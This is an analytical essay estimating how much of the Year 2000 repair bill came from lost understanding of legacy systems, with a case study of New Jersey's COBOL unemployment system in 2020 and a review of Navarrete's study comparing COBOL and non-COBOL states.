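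How agencies used the emergency money suggests that they had largely finished looking for dates by 1999. Civilian agencies had received about $1.7 billion of the $3.35 billion Congress set aside by May. They used roughly $700 million to repair, test and install systems, and roughly another $700 million went to a mixed category, mostly replacement personal computers and network equipment. Defense planned to spend its $935 million on testing ($525 million), contingency planning ($262 million) and operational evaluations ($148 million). GAO also found that some agencies were using emergency money to make up for cuts in their ordinary budgets, even though not all of the work concerned Year 2000.

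Even the $8.7 billion is not a firm record of spending. It includes $311 million that Health and Human Services would need only if Medicare's systems had problems. Nine of the 24 agencies had not tracked their actual Year 2000 costs separately through fiscal year 1998. The Interior Department said nobody had ever required it to track them.

Company estimates rose too, though by less. In early 1999 the Senate Special Committee on the Year 2000 Technology Problem listed ten companies to illustrate the trend. AT&T's estimate had risen from $300 million to $900 million and Sears's from $63 million to $143 million. The ten estimates combined had risen by more than three-quarters, but the list does not show how much of the increase came from harder code repairs and how much from added equipment.

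### How much of the bill lost understanding explains

Nobody recorded how much of the $100 billion was spent relearning systems. We can still estimate it roughly by subtracting the costs that had other causes, then judging how much of the remaining work a team that already understood the systems could have avoided.

The largest item to remove is replacement equipment and software. About 40% of the civilian agencies' emergency spending went to a category that consisted mostly of new computers and networks. The share was probably lower in earlier years, when agencies were concentrating on their central systems. Some private companies also spent heavily on equipment. Lamonts Apparel, a chain of 38 department stores, spent $10 million on new registers and other hardware, and cited unexpected Year 2000 costs when it filed for bankruptcy protection. It might have had to replace the old registers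 even if its managers had understood them perfectly.

Many purchases of this kind were upgrades that companies would have made a few years later anyway. Brown and Campbell thought that bringing them forward offset some of the cost, and the Commerce Secretary, William Daley, expected benefits from the newer systems. Subtracting these purchases and the spending on contingency plans, public outreach and project offices leaves perhaps 50% to 75% of the total for work on software.

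Testing took at least half the effort in the software work. Brown and Campbell describe the repairs themselves as relatively inexpensive, so finding and analysing dates must have taken most of the rest. A reasonable estimate for this is 20% to 35% of the software work.

The last step is mostly guesswork. A team with good records would still have had to search its code, as SSA's programmers did, but it would have known which programs to search and what the fields meant. It might have saved between a quarter and three-quarters of the searching. It could also have done less testing, plausibly by 5% to 20%.

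| Out of every $100 spent | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Work on software | $50 | $60 | $75 |
| Finding and analysing dates | $10 | $15 | $26 |
| Searching that a well-informed team would have avoided | $2.50 | $7.50 | $20 |
| Testing | $35 | $36 | $38 |
| Testing that a well-informed team would have avoided | $1.75 | $3.60 | $7.50 |
| Cost of lost understanding | about $4 | about $11 | about $27 |

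On these assumptions, lost understanding accounts for 4% to 27% of the repair cost, and about a tenth is a fair single guess. If the total was $100 billion, that is $4 billion to $27 billion. If the total could be anywhere from $50 billion to $150 billion, the range widens to about $2 billion to $40 billion.

The result depends most on how much search time good records would have saved. Measuring that would require timesheets for work on similar systems, some well documented and some not, with searching recorded separately from repair. Agencies that did not track their total costs could not have supplied these. There is good evidence, though, that good records would have saved some time. According to the Senate committee's final report, many firms and agencies discovered that their inventories of computer systems were inaccurate or missing, and many that kept their old systems documented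 them for the first time.

Brown and Campbell explain that technicians often could not tell whether an embedded chip in a pump or a traffic light used the date, so checking was expensive and many businesses replaced the equipment instead. In late 1998 and early 1999, experts expected 2% to 3% of embedded chips to fail. By the last quarter of 1999, analysis of test results had reduced that estimate to 0.001%. People therefore spent a great deal to learn that almost all of these devices were safe. Ignorance caused that cost, but most owners had not lost any understanding, because they had never known what was inside the equipment. The table leaves out these checks, and including them would raise the share by an unknown amount.

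### Countries and firms that spent little

The best-known critic of the spending is John Quiggin, an economist at the University of Queensland who had already argued in 1999 that the danger was exaggerated. In *The Y2K scare*, Quiggin (2005) concluded that most of the money spent specifically on Year 2000 compliance was wasted. He argued that organisations should have repaired a few critical systems in advance and fixed the rest if they failed.

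Quiggin's main evidence is that those who did little fared about as well as those who did a lot. Italy's official Year 2000 body first met in February 1999, and its head estimated that only 15% of Italians knew what the millennium bug was. Italy repaired only critical systems, and most advocates of a serious effort thought even those repairs were inadequate. In November 1999 a British group, Taskforce 2000, advised travellers to avoid Italy, Germany and several other countries for five weeks around the New Year. Nothing serious happened in any of them. Quiggin argued that if old mainframe code was the danger, the countries that relied on it most should have suffered most.

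Defenders answer that the late starters benefited from other people's work. According to the Senate committee, they could use American diagnostic tools and several years of American experience, and could make repairs faster than anyone had thought possible. Multinational companies repaired their own foreign sites. Many countries and organisations set their computers' clocks back, which only postponed the problem. The International Y2K Cooperation Center (2000), founded under the United Nations with World Bank money, described a network of officials and private partners in more than 170 countries.

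Quiggin had two replies. If safety depended on checking huge numbers of individual devices, borrowed information could not have replaced the checking. And if borrowing worked so well, Australia should have done the same instead of spending an estimated A$12 billion. (Quiggin suspected that this official figure was too high, since the national government's own programme cost A$544 million.)

The reply about checking is only partly right. When a supplier corrects an accounting package, customers in every country can install the correction without understanding it. Borrowed corrections can therefore explain why small offices had so little trouble, but not why systems that organisations had written for themselves also had little, because no American patch would repair an Italian ministry's own COBOL. Quiggin's point about Australia is stronger. A country of its size could have waited for others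 to develop the tools, although somebody had to develop them first.

But Italy did repair its critical systems, and Brown and Campbell point out that every European bank had to review and revise its computer systems for the launch of the euro in January 1999. Italy's experience is good evidence that repairing less important systems in advance was often unnecessary, but not that a country could safely have left its payment systems unrepaired.

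The same difficulty affects the comparison with small firms. The United States had more than 23 million of them, many had done nothing, and few reported failures. The federal government's own Year 2000 council accepted that most faults could be fixed without inconveniencing anyone. Quiggin took this to mean that most small firms had successfully used "fix on failure", and would have extended the approach to the vast majority of systems in large companies and government. That is a big step, because a small shop with a faulty till can write out receipts by hand for a day, but a pension agency cannot easily do its work by hand for millions of people.

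### When waiting for a failure is cheaper

The great advantage of fixing on failure is that a failure shows where the fault is. Brown and Campbell noted that firms were leaving much of their less important work until after the New Year because faults would then cost much less to find and diagnose. By waiting, an organisation that has lost track of its own code avoids much of the cost of recovering that understanding.

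It works only if the failure is visible, waiting does little harm, and somebody can repair the fault quickly. The invented benefits program would fail the first condition if it stored ages without a plus or minus sign, because the wrong age would look plausible and the program would keep paying the wrong amount. An organisation that no longer understands its system may not meet the last condition, because its staff could notice a wrong payment without knowing which routine produced it.

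Quiggin's exception for critical systems covered only those that have to respond continuously, such as an aeroplane's navigation system. Most benefit payments would have fallen outside it because they run in batches at set times. Looking back after 25 years, in *Y2K*, Quiggin took a broader view and agreed that the repairs had succeeded for large organisations whose critical systems relied on correct dates. Quiggin now complained mainly about what happened elsewhere. Quiggin had sat on the board of a government body that mostly produced reports, and it was told to check even its microwave ovens.

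Quiggin also argued that the events of 1999 should have settled the question. Many organisations began their 2000 financial year during 1999, so their programs were already handling dates in 2000. Gartner expected 35% of all failures to occur in 1999, which implied about twice as many in 2000. Nobody had reported a critical failure in 1999, so the best forecast for 2000 was that there would be none.

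This calculation has two problems. Brown and Campbell observed that the faults appearing before the New Year were often in forecasting and scheduling, which organisations can usually manage without for a while. Early failures were therefore a poor guide to what would happen when payment and billing programs reached 2000. Also, by 1999 many organisations had already repaired their most important systems, so the lack of failures could not show what would have happened without those repairs.

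The timing also limits how much money Quiggin's advice could have saved. By IDC's figures, Americans had spent $79 billion of the eventual $114 billion by the end of 1998. Stopping all work on 1 January 1999 would have saved at most about $35 billion, or 30%. To save more, they would have had to stop earlier, on weaker evidence.

### Faults found and failures that happened

Repair teams found a great many faults, including 1,565 errors in code that SSA had already repaired. In surveys before the New Year, over 70% of companies said they had already experienced Year 2000 glitches. But the number of faults does not show how much harm they would have done. IDC estimated that only 0.2% of Year 2000 bugs would cause critical problems for a business, and at that rate about three of SSA's errors would have been critical. An error that printed the wrong century on a report would have harmed nobody,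 but one in the program that issues the monthly payments could have done serious harm.

The faults that people missed are some evidence of what unrepaired ones could do. The Senate committee's final report lists several hundred incidents, though the committee warned that it could not verify each one or be sure that the date had caused it. A fault at a bank delayed $50 million in Medicare payments by a day, and one Medicare contractor received about 11,000 claims dated 1900 or 2099. A military satellite intelligence system failed at its ground station. Merchants who had not installed a free upgrade charged some customers' credit cards twice. A court system in Bari, Italy, erased its data for 1999.

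Some of the damage came from the repairs. About 20,000 households and businesses in Manatee County, Florida, got their utility bills a month late because changes meant to fix the date problem had introduced errors. In Milwaukee, the telephone company had to reprint the government listings in its directory after a Year 2000 update filled them with mistakes. Neither problem would have happened if the companies had left working software alone.

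The official record certainly omits some failures. Deseret News' *Bennett disbands panel on Y2K bug* reports that Senator Robert Bennett, who chaired the committee, said many people abroad had been too embarrassed to talk about theirs. The committee found that 32 countries had reported no incidents to the international centre's website, although reliable news services had reported many in those countries. Underreporting could easily hide hundreds of wrong invoices, but a missed pension payment to several million people would be hard to hide, so underreporting does not justify the more alarming predictions.

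Computerworld's *U.S. Congress Backs Federal Efforts on Y2K* (2000) reports another defence, from Stephen Horn, who chaired a House subcommittee on the problem. In January 2000 he argued that federal money had been well spent because listed companies had spent heavily too, and their boards would not have let them squander hundreds of millions of dollars. His argument depends on each board having weighed the risk independently, but Brown and Campbell expected companies with few competitors to copy one another's spending, since they could then pass the cost on to customers. Regulated monopolies had even more reason to fix everything.

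Quiggin adds that managers had little to gain from restraint. A manager who recommended waiting would get modest credit for the savings and all the blame for a failure, possibly in court. Nobody was likely to sue a company for preparing too much. Companies could therefore have overspent without anyone acting foolishly, though this argument is no basis for estimating by how much.

### What the quiet New Year can prove

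The repairs may have prevented serious failures in the United States, or there may have been few to prevent. The calm there fits both explanations equally well. Telling them apart requires looking at systems that nobody repaired, but those were not a random sample, because the organisations that did nothing were mostly those with the least to lose. Brown and Campbell found that the industries most dependent on computers, and most important to the rest of the economy, had spent the most.

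The quiet New Year disproves the prediction of a general collapse, because enough computers worldwide remained unrepaired to start one if scattered failures could have spread between companies and countries. It is also strong evidence that the most expensive precautions in small firms, ordinary offices and everyday devices were not worth the money.

Without repair, many programs in the large payment systems would certainly have made arithmetic errors. It is uncertain how soon staff would have noticed the errors, how long they would have taken to correct them, and how many people would have gone unpaid in the meantime. The records of repair projects could have helped answer this if someone had judged what each fault would have done, but no government seems to have tried. Australia's official account ran to 17 pages without comparing costs and benefits, and Slate's *Was Y2K a Waste* noted in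 2009 that nobody had investigated the matter since the Senate committee.

The committee concluded that the spending had been necessary, but it relied on the testimony and research available in 1998 and early 1999. That evidence supports only the narrower claim that the decision to spend was reasonable given what people knew, which could be true even if much of the work turned out to be unnecessary. Repairing the large payment systems was probably worth the money, whether judged by what people knew then or by what turned out to be necessary. Much of the other work probably was not, but the surviving figures do not show how the $100 billion was divided between the two.

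If much of the spending was unnecessary, lost understanding may account for more of it than the estimated tenth or so. An organisation with a reliable record of which systems used dates, and for what, could have repaired the dangerous ones and safely left the others until they failed. Without that record, managers could not tell which were dangerous, so they paid to check nearly all of them.

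## New Jersey's unemployment system in 2020

New Jersey's Department of Labor and Workforce Development, which pays the state's unemployment benefits, had almost no warning in March 2020, whereas the people who repaired programs for the Year 2000 had known their deadline years ahead. Claims multiplied within two weeks, and by the end of the month Congress had changed who could claim benefits and how much they would get. The programs that calculated and paid the benefits were written in COBOL and ran on a system dating from the 1970s.

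### Two decades of postponed replacement

The core of the system was the Local Office Online Payment System (LOOPS), which runs on a mainframe. The department proposed modernising it in 2003 but never got the money, according to News 12's *Lawmakers ignored warnings that NJ's outdated unemployment system could cause problems* (2021). Evermore traced later attempts to modernise it in *New Jersey's Worker-centered Approach to Improving the Administration of Unemployment Insurance* (2023).

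A 2005 request for bids described LOOPS as an outdated, 30-year-old system. In 2008 the state hired a large technology firm to modernise everything from the claim form to the payments. By 2015 it had a new website for filing claims, but the questions there did not always match those in the older systems. An agent with a complicated claim might need five screens to cross-check and re-enter the data. The state also tried to work with New York, using federal money that required states to modernise in groups. Many of these groups broke up. The state then started rewriting the Reemployment Call Center system, which agents use to review claims, in Java, a newer language. The rewrite was not yet in service when Evermore's study appeared.

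NJBIZ's *Labor commissioner* mentions repeated advice to the administrations of Governor Phil Murphy and his predecessor, Chris Christie, to move away from COBOL. In 2021 the legislature's research office told a state senator's staff that New Jersey would have been "much better prepared" with the 2003 upgrades.

That is true only if the upgrades would have worked. Pennsylvania began replacing its COBOL system in 2006, and by 2017 the project had cost $350 million and was widely regarded as a failure, according to WHYY's *Why N.J. wants coders fluent in a 60-year-old language*. Evermore cites a federal technology consultancy's estimate that only 13% of major government computer overhauls succeed. New Jersey's governors may have been wrong to wait, but the state could easily have spent the money and still entered 2020 with the old mainframe and a half-finished replacement.

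### The surge and the call for volunteers

New Jersey received 7,910 new claims in the first week of March 2020, 155,454 in the week ending 21 March, and 205,515 the following week. On Saturday 4 April the labour commissioner, Robert Asaro-Angelo, reported a 1,600% increase and more than 206,000 claims in a week. The percentage and the count probably describe different weeks, because 206,000 was only about a third more than the previous week's total. It was about 2,500% more than the total for the first week of March.

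At the same briefing, Murphy asked for people with "cobalt" skills, meaning COBOL. He said there would be many post-mortems, including one on "how the heck did we get here where we literally needed cobalt programmers", as quoted in StateScoop's *New Jersey needs COBOL coders to fix ailing unemployment system*. He did not explain what the programmers would do.

Two days later Murphy said that many COBOL programmers had offered to help, and New Jersey 101.5's *Remember COBOL?* reported that he and the state's chief innovation officer, Beth Noveck, were already using a lot of volunteer help. By 22 April about 3,000 people had applied to help with the surge in claims. Michigan Public's *'COBOL Cowboys' Aim To Rescue Sluggish State Unemployment Systems* (2020) reported that state officials then told NPR that New Jersey was "sufficiently staffed on COBOL needs".

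These volunteers probably didn't change any of the COBOL. Ad Hoc's *The problem might not be COBOL* (2020), a post by a company that builds government websites, says that New Jersey hired no COBOL developers in the end. The Beeck Center's *Four Ways State Government Digital Service Teams Can Support the COVID-19 Response* records other volunteer work. Volunteers helped build an online tool that showed small businesses which emergency aid they qualified for, and supply-chain experts assessed the state's stocks.

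The one possible exception is COBOL Cowboys, a Texas firm that places veteran programmers. Its founder, Bill Hinshaw, was in contact with the state early in the crisis. Booker's *Decades-old unemployment systems can't handle record demand* reported on 19 April that New Jersey had not called in the firm. A year later, Beach Radio's *Anger and incredulity at hearing on NJ's unemployment system* said that the firm had "helped the state last spring", without saying how.

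The New Jersey State Auditor's *Department of Labor and Workforce Development Division of Unemployment Insurance* records that the division rehired retired employees for claims and computer work, the equivalent of 18 full-time staff by June 2020 and 30 a year later. If the state lacked people who knew this particular system, retirees were a much better choice than outsiders who knew COBOL. The audit does not show how many of the retirees worked on software.

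### From web form to payment

The New Jersey State Auditor's earlier report, *Department of Labor and Workforce Development Unemployment Systems* (November 2022), describes how a claim was processed. Suppose a waiter lost his job in April 2020. He created an account on the website or used the automated telephone line, and answered the questions. The Reemployment Call Center system then checked his claim. If nothing needed a person's attention, the claim moved to LOOPS at the end of the day, and the mainframe processed it overnight. If LOOPS rejected the claim, an employee had to deal with it in the call center system. The waiter also had to certify every week that he was still eligible. The money then went to his bank account or a prepaid card.

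People trying to create accounts, the first step in the process, got error pages or watched the site load without end. Asaro-Angelo compared the system to a stadium with 10,000 seats and a million people outside. Some of the errors were deliberate. The department had been suggesting log-on times based on people's Social Security numbers, and when too many ignored the schedule, it changed the website to turn them away with an error message.

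The next obstacle was review by an agent, which about half of new claims needed, the same share as before the pandemic. As weekly claims rose from 7,910 to 206,000, the number needing review rose from about 4,000 to about 103,000. The department's call centre could take at most 10,000 calls a week. A 2021 news report, reposted by the Garden State Initiative, described a 64-year-old man from Neptune who had to speak to an agent because he had trouble with one question on the form. It took him nearly a month to reach one, and six weeks later he still had no money.

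Claims could also stall after that. In some months of 2020, more than 20,000 claims had mistakes such as a wrong bank code. Others raised a question of eligibility, such as whether the claimant had resigned, which an examiner had to decide. The backlog of these cases reached about 200,000 that year. Specialists had to adjust still other claims by hand because the mainframe's existing automatic routines could not process them.

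### More claims and new rules

The surge and the new federal law tested different things. More claims of the old kind need more computing capacity and more agents, but the program can stay as it is. A new rule may affect only a few people, yet someone has to find the right place in the code, change it and check what else depends on it. Only the second task requires much system understanding. The auditor's figures make it possible to tell the two apart:

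| Eight months beginning | New claims | Weekly certifications | Changes to LOOPS programs |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 2019 | 332,335 | 3,200,108 | 30 |
| March 2020 | 1,744,339 | 14,241,103 | 120 |
| November 2020 | 495,872 | 4,644,128 | 76 |
| July 2021 | 326,260 | 3,633,217 | 70 |

By the second half of 2021, new claims had returned to their pre-pandemic level, but programmers were still changing LOOPS more than twice as often as before.

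The department dealt with the capacity problem fairly quickly. Between 17 March and 14 April 2020, its staff changed 29 settings in the web part of the system, 11 of which only added capacity. The auditor thought they could have made those 11 before the surge. In April they also upgraded the mainframe's processor. By March 2021, up to 280,000 people a day could certify or check a claim, about twice as many as before.

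The new rules came from the CARES Act, the federal relief law of 27 March 2020, which gave the states three programmes to set up. Federal Pandemic Unemployment Compensation added $600 a week to every benefit. Pandemic Emergency Unemployment Compensation paid for more weeks of benefits after a claimant had used up the state's usual 26. Pandemic Unemployment Assistance covered people who had never qualified before, such as the self-employed, so it needed its own eligibility rules.

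This is the most plausible reason for Murphy's call, which came eight days after the law. *Can't File for Unemployment?* (Finley, So and colleagues, 2020) quotes Thomas Klinect of the consultancy Gartner, who pointed out that states usually have months or years to rewrite software for a change of this size. An IBM vice-president quoted by AARP likewise said some states needed programmers to put the new eligibility rules into their COBOL.

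New Jersey began paying the $600 weekly federal supplement on 14 April, 18 days after the law. Pandemic Unemployment Assistance took a little over a month, and unemployment staff rather than programmers set up its platform. It brought in 330,000 independent contractors and self-employed people. The New Jersey Department of Labor's *COVID-19, One Year Later* (2021) calls the federal programmes, rather than the computer system, the biggest hurdle to processing claims. But it also says that the system "was not designed" for these workers, so the computer system was part of that hurdle.

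A month's wait was serious for someone without income, but lost understanding probably explains little of it. Evermore found that New Jersey's time was about average for the states, which ran many different systems. Any team would have needed time to interpret the law, write the rules and test them, and federal officials later revised their guidance dozens of times.

### The flat $600

Congress added the same $600 a week to everyone's benefit, but it could have raised each person's benefit to a chosen share of their old wages instead. New Jersey normally pays 60% of a person's average weekly wage, up to a maximum. Someone who had earned $500 a week therefore received $300, or $900 with the supplement, which was $400 more than their old wage. Someone who had earned $1,000 received $600, or $1,200 with the supplement, which was $200 more than their old wage. Replacing their wages exactly would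 have taken supplements of $200 and $400, respectively.

A program can pay the flat sum by adding a constant to each payment. The proportional sum requires it to retrieve the person's wages, apply the new percentage and subtract the existing benefit. The arithmetic is simple, but 53 states and territories calculate benefits under their own rules, so one federal formula would have required 53 different changes to code that people relied on for rent money.

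Polizeros' *Why aging COBOL systems are hard to upgrade* (2020) attributes the flat sum to the difficulty of changing a percentage in 50 state systems. A blog post is weak evidence of what legislators were thinking, and a flat sum was attractive anyway because it was simple. But if the state systems did help rule out a proportional supplement, old software affected how much every claimant in the country received. Lost understanding would not explain all of that effect, because even programmers who knew their code perfectly might have needed longer than Congress was willing to wait.

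### How few people maintained these systems

On 14 April 2020, The Verge's *Unemployment checks are being held up by a coding language almost nobody knows* reported a survey in which at least 12 states said they still used some COBOL to run unemployment benefits. Rhode Island had three COBOL programmers. Colorado had one working full-time and was bringing back another for the pandemic. California relied on long-standing contracts with outside firms.

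These numbers are alarming, though a small staff may still know its code well. Colorado had been a month or two away from leaving COBOL, which may be why it had so few programmers left. But if its one full-time programmer had fallen ill, the state might have had nobody who could change the system.

New Jersey published no comparable number. The state's technology office told WHYY that it had employees who knew COBOL and were working to keep the system running. Finley and colleagues noticed that the office's website listed no vacancies for COBOL programmers or anyone else, while the state was asking people with valuable skills to work for free.

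### Hicks's objection

In *Built to Last*, the historian of technology Mar Hicks (2020) argued that states had blamed the wrong software. According to Hicks, the New Jersey website that failed was written in Java, a much newer language, while the COBOL behind it "trundled along". Hicks also argued that states did not really need the volunteers and did not accept their help, and that they had laid off the people who should have been maintaining the systems, then told the public that programmers with obsolete skills had retired. Hicks added that there were plenty of young COBOL programmers, and that most members of one large Facebook group for COBOL programmers were between 25 and 35.

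The first part of this holds up well. The errors in screenshots of the New Jersey website came from Java, according to Finley and colleagues. Chris Rein, the state's chief technology officer, told WHYY that the challenge was scaling the infrastructure and not the language. Hinshaw told Communications of the ACM's *COBOL Programmers are Back In Demand. Seriously* that the mainframe had processed every claim that reached it. (He was less consistent elsewhere. To The Verge and Booker he blamed old hardware, and in 2021 he estimated that fixing the mainframe side would cost $25 million. His firm sells COBOL expertise.)

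The auditor's evidence is better because it comes from the system's logs. Between 1 March and 1 May 2020 the mainframe ran about 68,000 daily programs, of which 121, or 0.18%, failed to finish properly. Staff usually fixed the problem the same night. The auditor found no sign that the surge had increased errors or that the errors had significantly delayed claims.

But the same audit counts against Hicks's claim that the website was responsible. The auditor identified 12 incidents in those two months that might have stopped people from filing or certifying. They lasted 84 minutes on average and together took up at most 1.6% of the available time. The auditor found no evidence that computer deficiencies of any kind had delayed claims.

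That conclusion understates the website's problems. An outage log records when a service was down, but not how many people couldn't get in because it was full. The 1.6% therefore doesn't reflect people the site turned away for arriving outside their assigned half-hour. Still, a crowded website delays people by hours or days, and many New Jersey residents waited for months. Most of those long waits came after people got through the website, when their claims needed an agent or an examiner.

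Hicks's explanation, staff cuts, is harder to check. Neither the essay nor the two audits give the number of programmers laid off in New Jersey. The auditor mentions a loss of claims examiners, but through promotion and retirement, not layoffs. Hicks has some official support from Nebraska, where the Office of the CIO's *Legacy Attitudes* (2021) also rejects COBOL as the cause and attributes the problems to years of neglected maintenance. Such neglect could result from layoffs, unfilled posts, or money spent on failed replacements, and New Jersey had certainly spent money on failed replacements.

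### How well the state understood its own code

The auditor asked whether the department had understood its claims system before the pandemic, and found that it had a "comprehensive understanding" of how claims moved from one component to the next. Evermore describes the programs themselves as a fragile and poorly documented "black box", altered by so many developers over the years that any change might have unintended effects. Both accounts could be right, because staff can know which system receives a claim without knowing why a routine inside it treats one group of claimants differently.

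The audit contains some evidence for Evermore's view. The department admitted that it had no formal documentation of the changes it made to LOOPS before or during the pandemic, so the auditor had to read comments in the code and talk to staff at length to find out what programmers had done. The department had to reverse two of the 35 pandemic-related changes that the auditor selected. Nobody had tested these two changes properly, so haste explains the failures at least as well as lost understanding does. Neither change directly concerned claims processing. Because the auditor did not select the 35 changes at random, two in 35 can't be taken as the error rate for all 296 changes in the table.

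Stronger evidence comes from the claims that specialists had to adjust by hand. The New Jersey Department of Labor's *2024 Annual Report on the Performance of New Jersey's Unemployment Insurance System* (2024) describes these as the department's largest backlog and one reason it had been slow to make first payments. The mainframe could not process them automatically, and the work was so complex that new staff took a long time to learn it. This is hard to reconcile with the auditor's finding that computer deficiencies had caused no delays. The auditor had checked whether the programs ran without errors, but a program can do so and still leave thousands of difficult claims for staff to process.

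It is not clear why nobody had automated that work. Perhaps programmers no longer understood the code well enough to risk changing it, perhaps they had no time, or perhaps the cases were too varied. Lost understanding may have contributed to the long delays of 2020, but it had little to do with the crashes that led to the public story about COBOL.

### Recovery with the COBOL in place

New Jersey recovered mainly by hiring people and improving the parts of the system that claimants see. By March 2021 it was about to have 1,500 people working on unemployment, three times as many as before, including 500 in a contracted call centre. The department boasted that there had been only 30 hours in a year when claimants could not file or certify. Murphy, who had asked how the state had got here, now opposed replacing the system. The department estimated that a replacement would cost $200 million,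 and he said that spending this without a federal overhaul of unemployment insurance would be "throwing good money after bad". His budget proposed $7.75 million for upgrades.

Evermore's study describes the smaller repairs. Claimants had to certify during an assigned 30-minute period each week, and the old technology did not allow a longer one. More than half of them used phones, but the website did not work properly on phones. State and federal technologists therefore kept the time limit, made the pages usable on a phone and simplified the wording. This took weeks. Later they rewrote the application form, replacing the legal phrase "able and available" with the question "Can you start full-time work immediately?" Applicants finished the new form 48 minutes faster on average.

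Evermore interviewed the people who ran these projects and wrote with the department's cooperation, so the account is friendly. It still shows that a state can improve an unemployment system a great deal without changing most of its COBOL. The old code did limit the technologists. They had to fit the new form to the Reemployment Call Center system, which was rigid and needed more custom work than anything else. State leaders also concluded that they should have begun by mapping the whole process. The state would have had to do that work to recover its understanding of the system, whether it repaired the system or replaced it.

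Even with the new form, many first payments were late. Federal standards require states to make 87% of first payments within 21 days. New Jersey averaged 66.7% from April 2020 to the end of 2022, slightly above the national average, and reached 74.1% in the year to September 2024.

Since April 2024 all ordinary claimants have filed through the new application. The department reported at the end of that year that the technical infrastructure behind it had not had a significant overhaul since the late 1970s. Its list of future work still included replacing the part that decides whether people have earned enough to qualify and calculates their payments. An $11.25 million federal grant for modernisation runs until March 2028, so New Jersey was probably still calculating benefits in COBOL in 2026.

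## Whether states with COBOL systems did worse in 2020

Every state's unemployment office struggled in the spring of 2020, so New Jersey's troubles alone cannot show that old software was to blame. *COBOLing Together UI Benefits* (Navarrete 2026) provides better evidence by comparing the 28 states that still ran their unemployment insurance (UI) on COBOL with the 22 that had replaced it. Card spending fell further in the COBOL states, and more of their claimants waited over 70 days for a first payment. Michael Navarrete, an economist at the Federal Reserve Bank of Atlanta, has revised the study several times since 2021, and its estimate of the economic damage has shrunk from $181 billion to $40 billion.

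### Sorting the states and measuring the harm

All 50 states once used COBOL for these benefits. Navarrete checked whether each state still did in 2020, using news articles for 26 states, a list from the state agencies' national association for 13, and e-mails to officials for seven. Information on the last four came from a records request, two office reports and a job advertisement. Washington, DC, also used COBOL, but the study leaves it out for lack of spending data.

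News articles are a slightly risky source because reporters wrote about COBOL mostly where claims were going wrong, so struggling states were more likely to be labeled COBOL states. This bias is probably small, because replacements of benefits systems are public and others have counted them. The Century Foundation, a think tank that studied these projects with two worker advocacy groups, also lists 22 states that replaced their systems. The two lists differ on at least Montana, which replaced its system in 2001 but which Navarrete classes as a COBOL state. Using the national association's definition of an antiquated system would reclassify only Alabama and Nebraska, and Navarrete reports that this does not change the results.

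The spending data come from Affinity Solutions, whose records cover about a tenth of American credit and debit card purchases. Researchers at Harvard-based Opportunity Insights turn the data into a daily index for each state. They divide a day's spending by spending in the same period of 2019, then divide that ratio by the same ratio for January 2020. If a state's spending was 5% above the previous year in January and 26.5% below it in late March, 0.735 divided by 1.05 is 0.70, so the index is minus 30%. Both groups of states reached their lowest point on 30 March, about 30 points below January. Wisconsin was down 41.9 points that day.

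The study measures payment delays with the monthly reports that states send to the federal Department of Labor. These group first payments by how long the claimant had waited, and the longest category is over 70 days. A claim enters the figures only when the state pays it, so someone who filed in March and was paid in July counts as a July delay. Navarrete drops March, April and May 2020 from this part of the analysis because no claim from the surge could yet have been 70 days old. The reports also omit everyone who failed to complete the application, and they cover only regular benefits, not the new federal programme for the self-employed.

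### The equation

Both comparisons use a two-way fixed-effects model:

```
Y(i,t) = α + β1·[Post(t) × COBOL(i)] + β2·[Post(t) × X(i)]
           + γ·Z(i,t) + φ(t) + ψ(i) + ε(i,t)
```

Y is the outcome in state i at time t, which is a day for card spending and a month for delays. COBOL is 1 for the 28 COBOL states and 0 for the rest. In the spending analysis, Post is 0 before 13 March 2020, when the president declared a national emergency, and 1 from that day on. The product of COBOL and Post is 1 only for COBOL states once the emergency was declared, so β1 measures how much more the outcome changed in COBOL states than elsewhere. If the index fell from 0 to −9 in COBOL states and from 0 to −6.2 in the others, β1 would be −2.8.

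The model is named for its two fixed effects, φ and ψ. φ accounts for anything that happened to all states on the same day, such as the arrival of federal stimulus payments, and ψ accounts for lasting differences between states. X stands for states' characteristics before the pandemic, chiefly Donald Trump's share of the 2016 vote, and β2 allows states that differ in these characteristics to follow different paths afterwards. Z stands for conditions that changed during the year, such as new COVID-19 cases. α is a constant, and ε is the variation the model doesn't explain.

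β1 measures the effect of the benefit systems only if spending in the two groups would have moved in parallel without the claims surge and the new rules. Spending in the two groups did move together from 1 February to 12 March, and official annual figures show similar patterns from 2012 to 2019. This supports the assumption for ordinary times, but it is little evidence of how people in the two groups would have reacted to a pandemic.

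### The estimates

Navarrete's preferred estimate is that card spending fell 2.8 percentage points more in COBOL states between 13 March and the end of 2020. It depends noticeably on what else the model takes into account:

| What the model takes into account | Extra fall in COBOL states, in points |
|---|---|
| State and day effects only | 4.1 |
| Trump's 2016 vote share as well (preferred) | 2.8 |
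| Also COVID-19 cases and deaths | 2.8 |
| Also five other state characteristics | 2.6 |
| Also the unemployment rate | 2.4 |
| Republican governor in place of vote share | 2.0 to 3.0 |
| Both governor and vote share | 2.1 to 2.6 |
| Matched comparison states (synthetic control) | 3.7 to 4.8 |

The five characteristics are hotels' and restaurants' share of income, urban population, benefit generosity, poverty and education. Navarrete considers the 2.4 estimate too low because late benefits could themselves have raised unemployment, in which case controlling for unemployment would remove part of the effect.

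The gap between the groups opened in early April, just after the first large wave of claims. It was widest, at 4.4 points, in the eleventh week after the emergency declaration, and was still 2.4 points at the end of the year. The 2.8-point estimate has a standard error of 1.3 points, so its 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.2 to 5.4 points. This is good evidence that the gap was above zero, but it may have been very small.

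The share of first payments that took more than 70 days rose by 2.1 percentage points more in COBOL states than in other states, or 3.8 points more after controlling for the five characteristics. The share that took at least five weeks rose by 3.1 to 4.4 points more.

### From $181 billion to $40 billion

The estimated cost of COBOL has fallen since 2021. The abstract of that year's draft, reproduced in Slashdot's *COBOLing Together Unemployment Insurance Benefits*, gave a 4.4-point fall in card spending and a GDP loss of $181 billion. *COBOLing Together UI Benefits* (Navarrete, 2024), a working paper for the Brookings Institution, lowered these estimates to 2.8 points and $105 billion. The abstract of the Atlanta Fed's version (Navarrete, 2025) kept the 2.8 points but gave no dollar figure.

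| Version | Extra fall in card spending | GDP loss | Period counted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 4.4 points | $181 billion (2012 dollars) | Not given in the abstract |
| September 2024 | 2.8 points | $105 billion (2019 dollars) | 13 March to 31 December |
| October 2025 | 2.8 points | None in the abstract | None |
| May 2026 | 2.8 points | $40 billion (2019 dollars) | 1 April to 31 July |

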